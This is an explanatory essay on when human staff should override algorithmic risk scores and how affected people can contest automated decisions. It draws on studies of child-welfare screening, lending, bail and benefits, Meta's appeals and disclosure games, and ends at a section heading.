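In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports of possible child neglect or abuse. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turned hundreds of administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. It marked some high-risk reports for "mandatory" investigation, although staff could still close them if a supervisor agreed. The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of the real values, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score.

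Researchers could not ethically show staff false scores on purpose, so the fault that produced them gave a rare chance to study how staff responded. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used data on 11,802 reports to compare the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher than the one shown, and around 30% of the others. The results of the investigations tended to support these decisions. Among investigated reports in that range, more than half of those with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

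Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory and 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake. At lower scores, they showed no clear sign of noticing when a score was too high. The errors people catch may depend on the job. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Maryland judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly high, but follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

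Staff had an advantage over the tool because they had information from the call itself and from the county's data system, which still displayed the correct records. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. The correct records gave them an advantage only while the fault lasted.

The staff may not have detected any errors. A person who read the file and ignored the score would produce much the same pattern, because the file and the correct score reflect the same facts. Staff did use the tool to some extent. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a mandatory flag, up from 58%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. But they investigated these high-risk reports about equally often no matter how low the displayed score was, which suggests that they relied mainly on the file in such cases. Whether or not they detected errors, they limited the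 damage from a broken model. The study is much weaker evidence that they could improve on a working one, because its main benchmark is the model's own correct score.

### Loan officers with half an hour per applicant

The slider experiment found that discretion improved lending on average. A more recent study of a lender in Zhejiang, China, looks at what makes discretion succeed or fail. The company relied on loan officers until 2020 and then automated its decisions. In mid-2023 it brought officers back, partly because a new 24% cap on interest rates limited how much the model could raise rates for risky borrowers.

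The company's AI now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application. The officer makes the final decision and must write down the reasons. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI would have refused 61% of them. Officers also lent more than the AI recommended, for longer and at lower rates.

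On average, the officers' changes increased profit by 0.21% of the amount lent, but reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. After the researchers capped the most extreme values, the effects ranged from a loss of 24% to a gain of 11%.

The small average gain is sensitive to assumptions about what the AI's terms would have earned, which nobody observed. For loans the AI would have refused, the researchers assume the money would have gone to other borrowers at the previous month's average interest rate. The AI's suggested rates for these loans were higher on average, so using them instead would reduce the officers' estimated contribution.

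The paper's worked example depends just as heavily on an assumption. The AI would have offered a borrower up to 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved up to 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the lender made 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that with half the limit the borrower would have drawn half as much, earning the lender 3,491 yuan. They therefore credit the officer with a gain of 2.44% of the loan. But the AI's limit would have covered the 100,000 the borrower drew. If the borrower had drawn that much at the AI's rate, the lender would have made about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's changes would have cost it 1.05% of the loan.

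In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Miao Liu is most concerned about how the paper treats default. If an officer approves a larger loan than the AI recommended and the borrower can't repay it, the calculation assumes that the borrower would also have defaulted on the AI's smaller loan. This excludes the most important kind of bad override, where the larger loan causes the default. To address this concern, Chen and colleagues repeat the analysis on loans that did not default and get mostly similar results, but that sample leaves out the same bad overrides.

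The comparisons between loans are more informative than the average. The table shows the difference, in percentage points of the amount lent, in the officers' contribution when a loan had a particular feature.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support | 12.7% | +0.5 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15.0% | +0.4 |
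| Notes are among the longest quarter | 25.3% | +0.4 |
| Notes discuss the firm's prospects | 14.1% | +0.2 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −1.0 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41.1% | −0.7 |
| Application came through staff in a remote area | 12.6% | −0.6 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.5 |
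| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.5 |
| Approval fell next to a public holiday | 5.0% | −0.4 |
| Approval fell in the busiest hours | 25.6% | −0.2 |

When the researchers instead assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount, up to the AI's limit, the results for shared origin, remote areas and lagging behind colleagues held up, but those for three of the five signs of private information did not.

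Chen and colleagues interpret requests for documents the AI had already processed as distrust of the algorithm. But in Allegheny County, rechecking the records protected families from the faulty score. Rechecking a model's inputs is presumably very valuable when they contain errors and wasted effort otherwise, so a lender shouldn't discourage it just because it had poor results in one year.

### A lending experiment on disagreement

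Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and only some saw the algorithm's reasons. According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a summary of this and related research, the evaluators first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. Their final decisions were better than both their first decisions and the algorithm's recommendations.

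The improvement came from a small number of corrections. In the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that the algorithm was already very accurate and that disagreeing with it too often made decisions worse. Most of the useful corrections came when the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed to contradict one another. These corrections reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing loans to people who later defaulted.

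Showing the algorithm's reasons helped evaluators who had rich information but worsened the results of those who had little. This might be because someone with a full file can check the stated reasons against it. In a related study by Lu and Zhang, people had fewer defaults than the machine alone only when they had both extensive information and explanations. Wang and colleagues found that differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results.

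### Car parts and new employees

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran an experiment in which merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts could override a data-driven tool (*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*). The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining products.

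One explanation is that merchants are more likely to have information the tool lacks about a newer product, because its sales history is short. But optimism could produce the same pattern. A merchant who habitually orders more than the tool recommends will look skilled while sales are rising and careless once sales level off, even with no special knowledge of either product.

Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers with high override rates made worse hires overall. This suggests that the managers' discretion made hiring less accurate. However, a manager with few good applicants might both override more often and hire weaker people. High override rates also don't identify bad decision-makers in every setting, since the best and worst bail judges overrode equally often.

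### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The most broadly supported explanation for helpful overrides is that staff have information the model lacks. Miao Liu's *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (2020) examined more than 30,000 loans from a Chinese lender that used no algorithm at the time. Its officers read each borrower's file and could phone the borrower with questions. A model using only the file would have raised profit by at least 38%. The model found 147 useful variables, while individual officers used 25 to 56. But the part of the officers' decisions that the file could not explain still predicted how the loans turned out. The officers were poor at analysing the data in the file but good at finding information it lacked. They learned more from calls when the file contained something striking, such as a large jump in cash flow, though they also overreacted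 to such entries.

In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed it, which suggests that they were adding something useful, while the weaker judges did worse than it. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that giving radiologists contextual information beyond the image improved their performance, while giving them AI predictions did not improve it on average.

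The main rival explanation is selection. The Zhejiang data contain only approved loans, so a note about a supportive family appears in the sample only if the officer made the loan. Officers may also write more when they are already confident in a loan and want to justify it. In that case, the notes would be associated with good loans but would not be the reason officers chose them. Liu suggests comparing loans that both the AI and the officer approved, where the officer changed only the terms.

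It also matters whether officers' incentives match the lender's, judging by the losses on loans to people from the officer's own province and on loans by officers who were behind their colleagues. The Zhejiang lender encouraged officers to compete by installing a large screen that displayed everyone's progress. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that officers may offer lower rates because other lenders are competing for the same borrower. They assume in their calculation that the borrower would have accepted the AI's higher rate, so some of the apparent losses may be sensible discounts to win customers rather than favours.

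In July 2024 the lender began to evaluate officers with equal weight on how many loans they approved and on the default rate of their loans from the previous 12 months. Afterwards, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and the losses linked to shared origin and remote areas shrank. Other losses grew, including those linked to officers lagging behind colleagues, borrowers with several loans and busy periods. Officers with more at stake may have relied more on their own judgment, even where the AI was better.

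The possible consequences for a judge also influence bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. They then returned to normal, and misconduct barely changed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a recommendation for leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. One possible reason is that judges can point to the recommendation if a decision goes wrong. Scrutiny can therefore change how often staff override recommendations without improving their overrides.

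The evidence on outcome feedback is weaker. The July 2024 policy made officers' past defaults count, but it also changed their incentives. Around then, the lender separated its loan department from the department that recruits borrowers, and officers were gaining experience with the AI. Any of these changes could explain officers' better use of private information.

The bail study shows that the wrong kind of feedback can do harm. After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges detained many more low-risk defendants without detectably reducing misconduct. That one case gave them almost no information about the next defendant. Judges also never find out which of the people they detained would have behaved well. To help its caseworkers learn, a benefits office would have to show them the results of all their overrides,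 or of a random sample, including payments they stopped unnecessarily.

Staff plausibly need time with each person to reduce errors, since they can hardly learn anything new without a chance to ask questions. The loan officers had half an hour with each applicant, while the bail judges typically asked the defendant nothing. But courts and lenders differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show much about the effect of time. Comparisons within the Zhejiang lender are closer, and results there were slightly worse in the busiest hours and around holidays. However, the company randomly assigned applicants to officers but not to times of day, so the loans approved at busy times may have been different to begin with. None of these studies varied how long staff had for each case.

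### Restrict overrides or redesign them

Angelova and colleagues conclude that automating release decisions in the city they studied could substantially reduce misconduct. The case for restricting overrides also includes the losses in retail and hiring, and a 2021 study that Angelova and colleagues cite on patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That study found that most of doctors' departures from treatment guidelines had no measurable justification. Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

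The opposing view is that a rule based on the average person wastes the knowledge of the best. About six of the 62 judges made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm. In another medical study that Angelova and colleagues mention, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. The doctors may have known when the guidelines did not apply, since ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

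A court that wanted to let only the good judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them. The judges in the study each handled about 610 cases and released about 500 people. If 16% of those 500 miss court or are rearrested, chance alone gives the judge's rate a margin of error of about 3.2 percentage points in either direction, which is larger than the average harm from overrides. The researchers can estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but they say their estimates are generally too imprecise to assess individual judges reliably. A caseworker with 50 overrides a year would be even harder to assess.

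Restricting overrides by type of case is more practical, because an organisation can pool the results of all its staff. The retailer could let merchants override the tool for growing products and require them to follow it for the rest, provided that the difference between the two groups isn't just due to optimism. Requiring a supervisor's approval is a milder restriction. Staff in Allegheny County still had considerable freedom under this rule, and closed about a third of the reports marked mandatory.

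Controls may work better when they ask staff for information instead of a final decision. In Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025), merchants at a car-parts chain raised profits by adjusting the forecasts that went into the system, whereas overriding the tool in the 2020 experiment had reduced profits. However, the two experiments differed in other ways, and neither compared the two designs directly.

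A less familiar option is to hide the prediction from the person doing the work. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process* describes a field experiment with the purchasing staff of a Chinese environmental technology firm. Buyers who saw the AI's recommendations put in less effort, and costs rose. When only their managers saw the recommendations, the buyers worked harder. In the benefits office, caseworkers could investigate a claim without seeing the score, and a supervisor could then compare their conclusion with the score.

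Both sides also have to consider how often the model will break. Most of the field studies measured overrides while the model was working normally, so their results leave out the errors that overrides can prevent during faults like the one in Allegheny County. Suppose overrides at the benefits office add five errors in an ordinary month but prevent 60 in a month when the payroll data fail. Allowing them would reduce errors overall if the data fail more often than one month in 13. The office could also install an automatic alarm for fields that suddenly fill with zeros. That would be cheaper than relying on overrides but would catch only the kinds of fault somebody had anticipated.

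## Letting affected people add facts before the decision takes effect

A caseworker may know that an employer often pays late, but only the woman who received back pay knows why her March income was so high. Unless she has already sent in a payslip, the benefits office has to ask her. It could ask before stopping her benefits, while she can still pay her rent, or afterwards, through an appeal.

### From notice to reply

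Asking beforehand takes six steps, and each costs something.

| Step | In the back-pay case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the pending decision | A letter and a text message warn her that payments will stop in 14 days | The office pays improper claims for two more weeks |
| The data relied on | The letter lists her recorded pay for the last 12 months | Someone has to make the records readable, and a misaddressed letter exposes them |
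| Facts that would change the result | The letter explains that pay for work in earlier months does not reduce a claim | Someone has to write the list, and dishonest claimants can read it too |
| A way to submit them | She can reply online, by post, by phone or through a welfare adviser | Each extra channel needs staff |
| A reader with power to act | A caseworker can correct the record, rerun the model and cancel the stop | Staff time, and some wrong clearances |
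| A reasoned reply | The office tells her that it accepted the payslip, or why it didn't | More time per case |

Managers are most likely to object to the delay. Suppose the average claim is worth 600 euros a month. Waiting two weeks costs the office up to about 21,000 euros on the 70 improper claims it has flagged, some of which it may recover. Stopping all 150 payments immediately would withhold about 24,000 euros over the same two weeks from the 80 people who are entitled to it. The office can pay them back later, but some may already have missed a rent payment.

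Of the six steps, showing people their data probably brings the most benefit for the effort. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records show too much debt for her income. The records may be out of date or contain a clerk's mistake. The bank could send her a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change to her data that would have produced a different result. If it mentions the debt ratio, she can work out that her real ratio already qualifies. But many changes could have reversed the refusal, and the explanation might describe a different one. Huang and Grote conclude that the bank should ask her whether its record is correct, and rerun the application if it isn't.

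People also need to know which facts matter. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows their habits but not which ones to mention. A good doctor asks questions, and the benefits office could do the same in its letter: "Your employer reported 1,700 euros for March, compared with about 900 in other months. Was any of this for work you did earlier?" The woman could answer that in a sentence, whereas she might leave a box marked "any comments" empty.

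A more elaborate option is to let people test the model themselves. The woman could enter 900 euros for March, see the flag disappear, and know that it was worth looking for her payslip. Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. They also suggest providing case workers who know the model and the law to help people decide what to ask. This would help the people who struggle most with forms, but it is the most expensive option they discuss.

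The office also has to decide how much proof to demand. Huang and Grote separate the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. The office could use both standards, so that a plausible explanation by phone postpones the stop and a payslip cancels it. If it required a payslip from the start, a claimant whose employer was slow to provide one could lose the money while waiting.

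Some evidence suggests that people value these steps. In an online experiment for the doctoral thesis *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), explanations and ways to appeal improved people's ratings of how fair the information and the procedure were. That is a reason to offer them, but fairness ratings provide little evidence about errors.

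### Evidence the model never had

Suppose every field in the woman's record is accurate. Her employer did pay her 1,700 euros in March, and most claims with such a jump are improper. Her claim is still proper, even though the model made no mistake with its data.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call the missing fact *neglected overruling evidence*. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is improper, $x$ the recorded data, $e$ the extra fact and $\tau$ the threshold above which the office acts. The fact overrules the flag if

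$$p(x) > \tau \quad \text{but} \quad p(x, e) \le \tau.$$

If the threshold is 0.6, a claim with the woman's record might have a 0.7 probability of being improper, and adding proof of back pay might lower that to 0.05. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the office should then reverse the decision by its own standards, because it set out to stop improper claims and this one isn't improper. Their other example is a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and a version history. A professor would take these into account, but a detection model that reads only the final text cannot.

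They support the argument with a theorem that perfect models make no more errors on average when they use additional facts. For a simple count of errors, this holds only if the decision threshold is one half. Suppose an office stops every claim with more than a 20% chance of being improper, and 100 claims each have a 10% chance. It pays them all and makes 10 errors. A new fact then shows that 40 of these claims have a 25% chance and the other 60 have none. The office stops the 40, and 30 of those people were entitled to their money, so errors have tripled. But a 20% threshold makes sense only if paying an improper claim is four times as bad as stopping a proper one, and with that weighting the total falls from 40 to 30. More evidence helps an ideal decision-maker reach its own goals, which may differ from the claimants' goals.

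The common methods for explaining a model could not have revealed the back pay, because it isn't an input. They all vary the person's data and record how the model's output changes. Counterfactual methods search for a small change that reverses the result. LIME estimates which inputs push the score up or down for people with similar data. Anchors searches for a few values that are enough to keep the result the same.

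A further argument from Freiesleben and colleagues applies even to mistakes within the model's own data. Suppose LIME indicates that a rejected borrower would have had a better chance by asking for a larger loan. That seems absurd and may well expose a fault, but the model could be wrong about people who ask for larger loans and still be right about this borrower. The researchers prove that such a clash between an explanation and common sense shows, at most, that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases. Most models do, so the lender has little reason to reverse this particular decision. Common sense can also mislead, since two nearly identical applicants should get different answers if one is 17 and the other is 18.

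Explanations can still remind people of relevant facts. In another example from Huang and Grote, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation cites the diet. Vegan diets are often low in iron, and iron deficiency can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual link doesn't apply. The explanation lets Yaojun object, but only because Yaojun knows how diet, iron and the condition are related.

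Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to know when equally good models would have disagreed about them. If the office trained ten models in the same way and seven flagged a claim while three did not, the estimated chance that a randomly chosen model misjudges the data would be at least 30%. The office could use such disagreements to decide whom to phone first. It would not find the woman this way, because all ten models would lack the information about her back pay and might all flag her.

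Overruling evidence is hard to handle in practice because nobody has a model of $p(x, e)$ for every fact a person might bring. The claimant therefore has to explain why the fact matters, and the two sides end up negotiating. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that answering everyone could be costly, but they reply that an organisation that can't support people in challenging its decisions should ask whether it ought to automate those decisions at all. That seems right for stopping someone's income and less obviously right for small decisions that are easy to reverse.

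### When a few chosen facts beat a long list

The office could avoid open-ended replies by sending everyone the same long questionnaire. This would produce tidy data that a model can use, but it would miss anything the designers hadn't thought of. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, analyse this choice mathematically. In their model, an algorithm sees the same large set of facts about every person. A human evaluator sees fewer facts, but these can differ from person to person because people can explain what is unusual about their own case. For example, a patient might mention that they are fasting, which changes what their dizziness means.

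The *value of context* is how much a person gains on average if the evaluator sees a small selection of extra facts about them instead of none. Iakovlev and Liang assume the selection is the best possible one for that person, which is generous about what a conversation can achieve. They still prove that this value shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows. They also assume that people don't know which of the extra facts matter or in which direction, and that outcomes don't become more predictable overall as the number of facts increases.

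An invented example shows why. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts determine whether a claim is proper (+1) or improper (−1), and that somebody assigned these values to the roughly one million possible combinations by tossing a coin. An evaluator who learns two facts about a claimant must average over the combinations that remain:

$$2^{18} = 262{,}144 \text{ combinations}, \qquad \text{typical estimate} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{262{,}144}} \approx 0.002 \text{ from zero}.$$

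The claimant could reveal any of 190 pairs of facts, but even the most favourable pair would move the estimate by less than 0.01 on average. An algorithm that sees 18 of the 20 facts has only four possible combinations of the other two left, so its estimate is typically about $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ from zero.

Iakovlev and Liang find that if the human sees 10% of the facts and the algorithm sees 90%, 14 facts can be enough to make the algorithm the better choice for people who benefit from accuracy. For people who are better off with a vague evaluation, the human eventually becomes the better choice as the number of facts grows.

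The woman with the back pay does not fit the assumptions. If somebody has told her the rule, she can tell exactly which fact matters and which way it should shift the decision. Iakovlev and Liang show that their result can fail when people know what some of the facts mean, or when so few facts matter that a person can disclose them all. In these situations, choosing facts for one person can beat a fixed list.

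So an office that applies written rules has good reason to invite explanations, and publishing the rules in plain language can make those explanations more useful. A lender that predicts default from thousands of weak signals is closer to the coin-tossing example. Its applicants have little idea which signals count, and a short conversation with them may add very little unless something dramatic has happened, such as losing a job.

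The comparison also treats the human and the algorithm as alternatives, but an interactive control can add the woman's one fact to everything the model already has. Adding context would then be a gain even if its value were modest. And Iakovlev and Liang leave out cases where the human can learn something that no algorithm has access to.

### Letting people choose what to report

People would rather keep some useful facts private. Medical risk scores may ask about HIV status, alcohol use or sexual practices, and patients usually can't tell whether answering will improve their own prediction. In *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) designed classifiers that let people decide at the moment of prediction whether to give such information.

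The worked example has 101 people, and everyone in the same group has the same true outcome. A generic model, which ignores age and sex, predicts "no" for everyone. A personalised model requires everyone to report their age and sex.

| Group | People | True outcome | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalised model | Errors if people choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 25 | Yes | 25 | 0 | 0 |
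| Older men | 25 | Yes | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Older women | 24 | No | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Young men | 27 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 101 | | 50 | 24 | 0 |

Requiring everyone to report their age and sex can halve a model's errors but leave all the remaining ones on older women, who would have been better off not reporting. This can easily happen when the model just adds an effect for age to an effect for sex. Such a model can't predict correctly for all four groups, so it makes the fewest errors by getting the smallest group wrong. In this example, young men gain nothing from reporting. If reporting is optional, older women and young men withhold their information, the other two groups report, and nobody gets a wrong prediction.

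To build such a system, Joren and colleagues train a pool of models and lay out the possible reporting choices as a tree, with "report nothing" at the root. They give each branch the model that works best for the people on it. They then remove every branch where reporting brings no improvement, so people never see a request for information the system can't use. People see the expected gain before they answer. The design must improve accuracy for each group that reports more, and must leave people who report nothing at least as well off as they would be under the generic model.

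Filling in missing data with guesses would not meet the second condition, because an older woman whose age and sex were guessed correctly would still get the worse prediction. Joren and colleagues compared their systems with this approach and with ordinary personalised models on several clinical prediction tasks. They report that their systems were more accurate and collected less unnecessary data for all groups that provided personal data. In simulations on one dataset, a version that collected one item at a time remained more accurate than the simplest opt-in design even when people found reporting burdensome.

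The method assumes that people want accurate predictions. Joren and colleagues note that some patients may prefer an inaccurate one when a model predicts organ failure to decide who gets a transplant. The 70 people the benefits office rightly flagged are in the same position and would report only what helped them. The method also works only with categories already in the training data, so it cannot use a new field such as back pay. The gains are group averages, so a person may still get a worse prediction by answering.

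An office without such a classifier can still use ideas from the design by leaving out questions that have never changed a result and telling people how an answer could help them.

### Language models that ask the questions

A language model could ask claimants the office's questions at any hour and in many languages, and follow up on vague answers. The best warning about how this can go wrong comes from medical advice. In the 2025 randomised study *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Some could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

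When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Part of the problem was that people told the models too little. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the relevant information. People also failed to pick up correct suggestions, so better questions would have closed only some of the gap. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and current ones may well ask better questions. But the study shows why an office should test a chatbot on claimants who leave things out rather than on complete case files.

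Simply telling a model to ask questions can make its answers worse. Li and colleagues found this in 2024 with MediQ, a test in which a model starts with partial information about a simulated patient and can ask for more. The models did better with a method that estimated their confidence first and asked questions only when it was low. For the benefits office, a safer design might have the language model ask about a short list of facts that the rules recognise. It could then pass the claimant's own words to the caseworker along with any summary, in case the summary leaves out an important detail.

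### Context in Meta's appeals

Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, ask people for context on a much larger scale, but only after removing a post. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025) describes the dispute over a meme that led to this option. A Facebook user in the United States posted a cartoon of a character facing two buttons, with a Turkish flag in place of the character's face. One button called the Armenian genocide a lie and the other said the Armenians had deserved it. Meta removed the post as hate speech. The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts Meta has agreed to follow, reversed the decision because a majority thought the user was condemning hatred or raising awareness of it.

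In 2021 the Oversight Board recommended letting people say in an appeal that their post was satire or condemnation. Meta added an option to provide context on Facebook in August 2023 and on Instagram that November. The option is meant to help reviewers see when a policy exception may apply, according to Turner (2024) in *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board*.

Meta counted more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board’s Impact on Meta* (2024) reports that eight in ten people added context, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives about 82% for one month of that half-year. Of those who added context, one in five said the post was meant to raise awareness (roughly 1.2 million appeals), and one in three said it was a joke (roughly 1.9 million). The Board says all of these appeals concerned hate speech,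 but Meta says people can add context to appeals under any policy.

These numbers show that most people will give a reason if it is easy. Reading the reasons takes more work. At one minute each, the roughly 5.8 million appeals with added context would take about 97,000 hours to review, or a month of full-time work for around 600 people. A ready-made reason like "it was a joke" is quicker to read but less informative, because someone who meant the insult can choose it just as easily.

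The published take-up figures don't include how many posts Meta restored because of the added context. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) credits the option with limiting wrongful removals but gives no count. The number can't be worked out from Meta's general statistics either. *Restored content* (2022) notes that the total for restored posts includes some that nobody appealed, and *Appealed content* advises against comparing appeals and restorations from the same quarter, because some appeals carry over from the previous one. Even a high restoration rate for appeals with context would be weak evidence that the context helped, since people with strong cases may be more likely to explain them. Meta could learn more by hiding the context from reviewers in a random sample of these appeals and comparing the outcomes with the rest.

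Later reports have added little on this point. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, repeats the 80% figure and states that the option now covers appeals under all of Meta's content rules. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, instead gives newer figures for notices, reporting that notification rates rose over a year by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram after Meta made its notices about removals under local law more specific.

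In 2023, Meta also began contacting people earlier, warning them when a post was very likely to break the rules. It issued warnings about more than 100 million pieces of content in 12 weeks. Users could then avoid a penalty by deleting the post and publishing a new version, but this meant Meta was asking people with legitimate posts to change them when a sentence of context might have been enough.

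### Who replies and who stays suspended

Suppose the benefits office now writes to everyone its model flags before stopping their payments. In one month, the model flags 150 people. Of the 80 wrongly flagged, 48 reply and caseworkers clear 40. Of the 70 rightly flagged, 20 reply and caseworkers wrongly clear five. Those five add to the 30 improper claims that the model misses.

| | Before | After replies |
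|---|---|---|
| Proper claims stopped | 80 | 40 |
| Improper claims paid | 30 | 35 |
| Total errors | 110 | 75 |

Reading 68 replies at half an hour each takes 34 hours, or about one hour for each error avoided. The office makes 40 fewer wrongful stops but five more improper payments. That trade-off is good unless paying an improper claim is more than eight times as bad as stopping a proper one.

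Of the 40 people still wrongly suspended, eight replied but failed to convince the caseworker, and 32 never replied. Better decisions by caseworkers could help only the eight, so the office should look first at why people don't reply. Some may have moved, be unable to read the language of the letter or be afraid of the office. Others may assume that the computer must be right.

Some groups will probably reply less often than others. Suppose the 80 wrongly flagged people belong to two groups of 40, and that 75% of the first group reply but only 45% of the second. Caseworkers treat both groups' replies the same way and clear five out of every six people who reply.

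| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Reply | 30 | 18 |
| Cleared | 25 | 15 |
| Still wrongly suspended | 15 | 25 |

Both groups are better off than before, when the office stopped payments to all 40 people in each. But the office now stops payments to ten more people in one group than in the other. Neither the model nor the caseworkers' reading of the replies is biased, so an audit of either would find nothing wrong.

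The gap can also grow if the office records every claim it hasn't cleared as improper and later retrains the model on those records. Each month would add 15 false labels for the first group and 25 for the second, so the new model would tend to flag the second group more often.

Not replying is evidence that a claim is improper, but the office would be wrong to treat it as an admission. Of the 82 people who didn't reply, 50 (61%) have improper claims, compared with 47% of everyone the model flagged. The other 32 are still entitled to their money.

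Yurrita Semperena's interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday lets suggest that people's ability to challenge a decision depends heavily on the officials they deal with and the third parties who help them. This is a reason to let a relative or welfare adviser reply on a claimant's behalf, and to phone claimants who don't reply. The office can't tell which of those claimants are honest, so it would have to call all 82. At ten minutes each, the calls would take about 14 hours, plus the time to consider what people say.

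If half of the silent people in each group responded, and caseworkers cleared the same shares as before, about 11 people in the first group and 16 in the second would remain wrongly suspended, which would halve the gap between the groups. Caseworkers would also wrongly clear about six more improper claims, so total errors would fall only from 75 to about 68.

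## Guarding against false and selective information

Anyone whose payment is about to stop can write "it was back pay", whether or not that is true. A claimant can also tell the truth selectively, by sending in a helpful payslip and not mentioning a second job. The benefits office can catch a lie by checking the statement against other records. A selective account would pass that check because everything in it is true, so the office needs a different defence against it.

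### When silence counts against people

Economists have a reassuring argument about selective accounts, known as the *unraveling* argument. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces it to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. The argument applies when people can prove the relevant facts and everyone knows who holds the proof.

Suppose 800 claimants each earned an extra 800 euros in March, and the part that was back pay is spread evenly across them from zero to 800 euros. Every claimant has a payslip showing their back pay, and more back pay means a larger benefit. If the office credited silent claimants with the average of 400 euros, everyone with more than 400 would send in their payslip. The average among the rest would be 200, and if the office credited them with that, everyone with more than 200 would send theirs too. This continues until only people with no back pay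 have a reason to stay silent, so the office can safely assume that anyone who sends nothing had no back pay.

Now add 100 claimants whose employers don't issue payslips. Their back pay also averages 400 euros, but they can't prove that they have no payslip. Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling fails in this situation. Here it stops at 200 euros. The 200 people whose payslips show less than that stay silent, and their back pay averages 100 euros. Together with the 100 people who have no payslip, the average for silent claimants is

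$$\frac{200 \times 100 + 100 \times 400}{300} = 200 \text{ euros}.$$

If the office credits silent claimants with 200 euros, nobody with a payslip gains by changing what they do. Claimants who hide their payslips get 100 euros too much credit on average, and those without payslips get 200 euros too little. Crediting silent claimants with nothing would hurt those without payslips even more.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses how some facts can also stay hidden when a decision has only a few possible results. If the office either pays or stops each claim, and would pay someone with average back pay, everyone might stay silent and get paid.

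### Rules that never reward leaving things out

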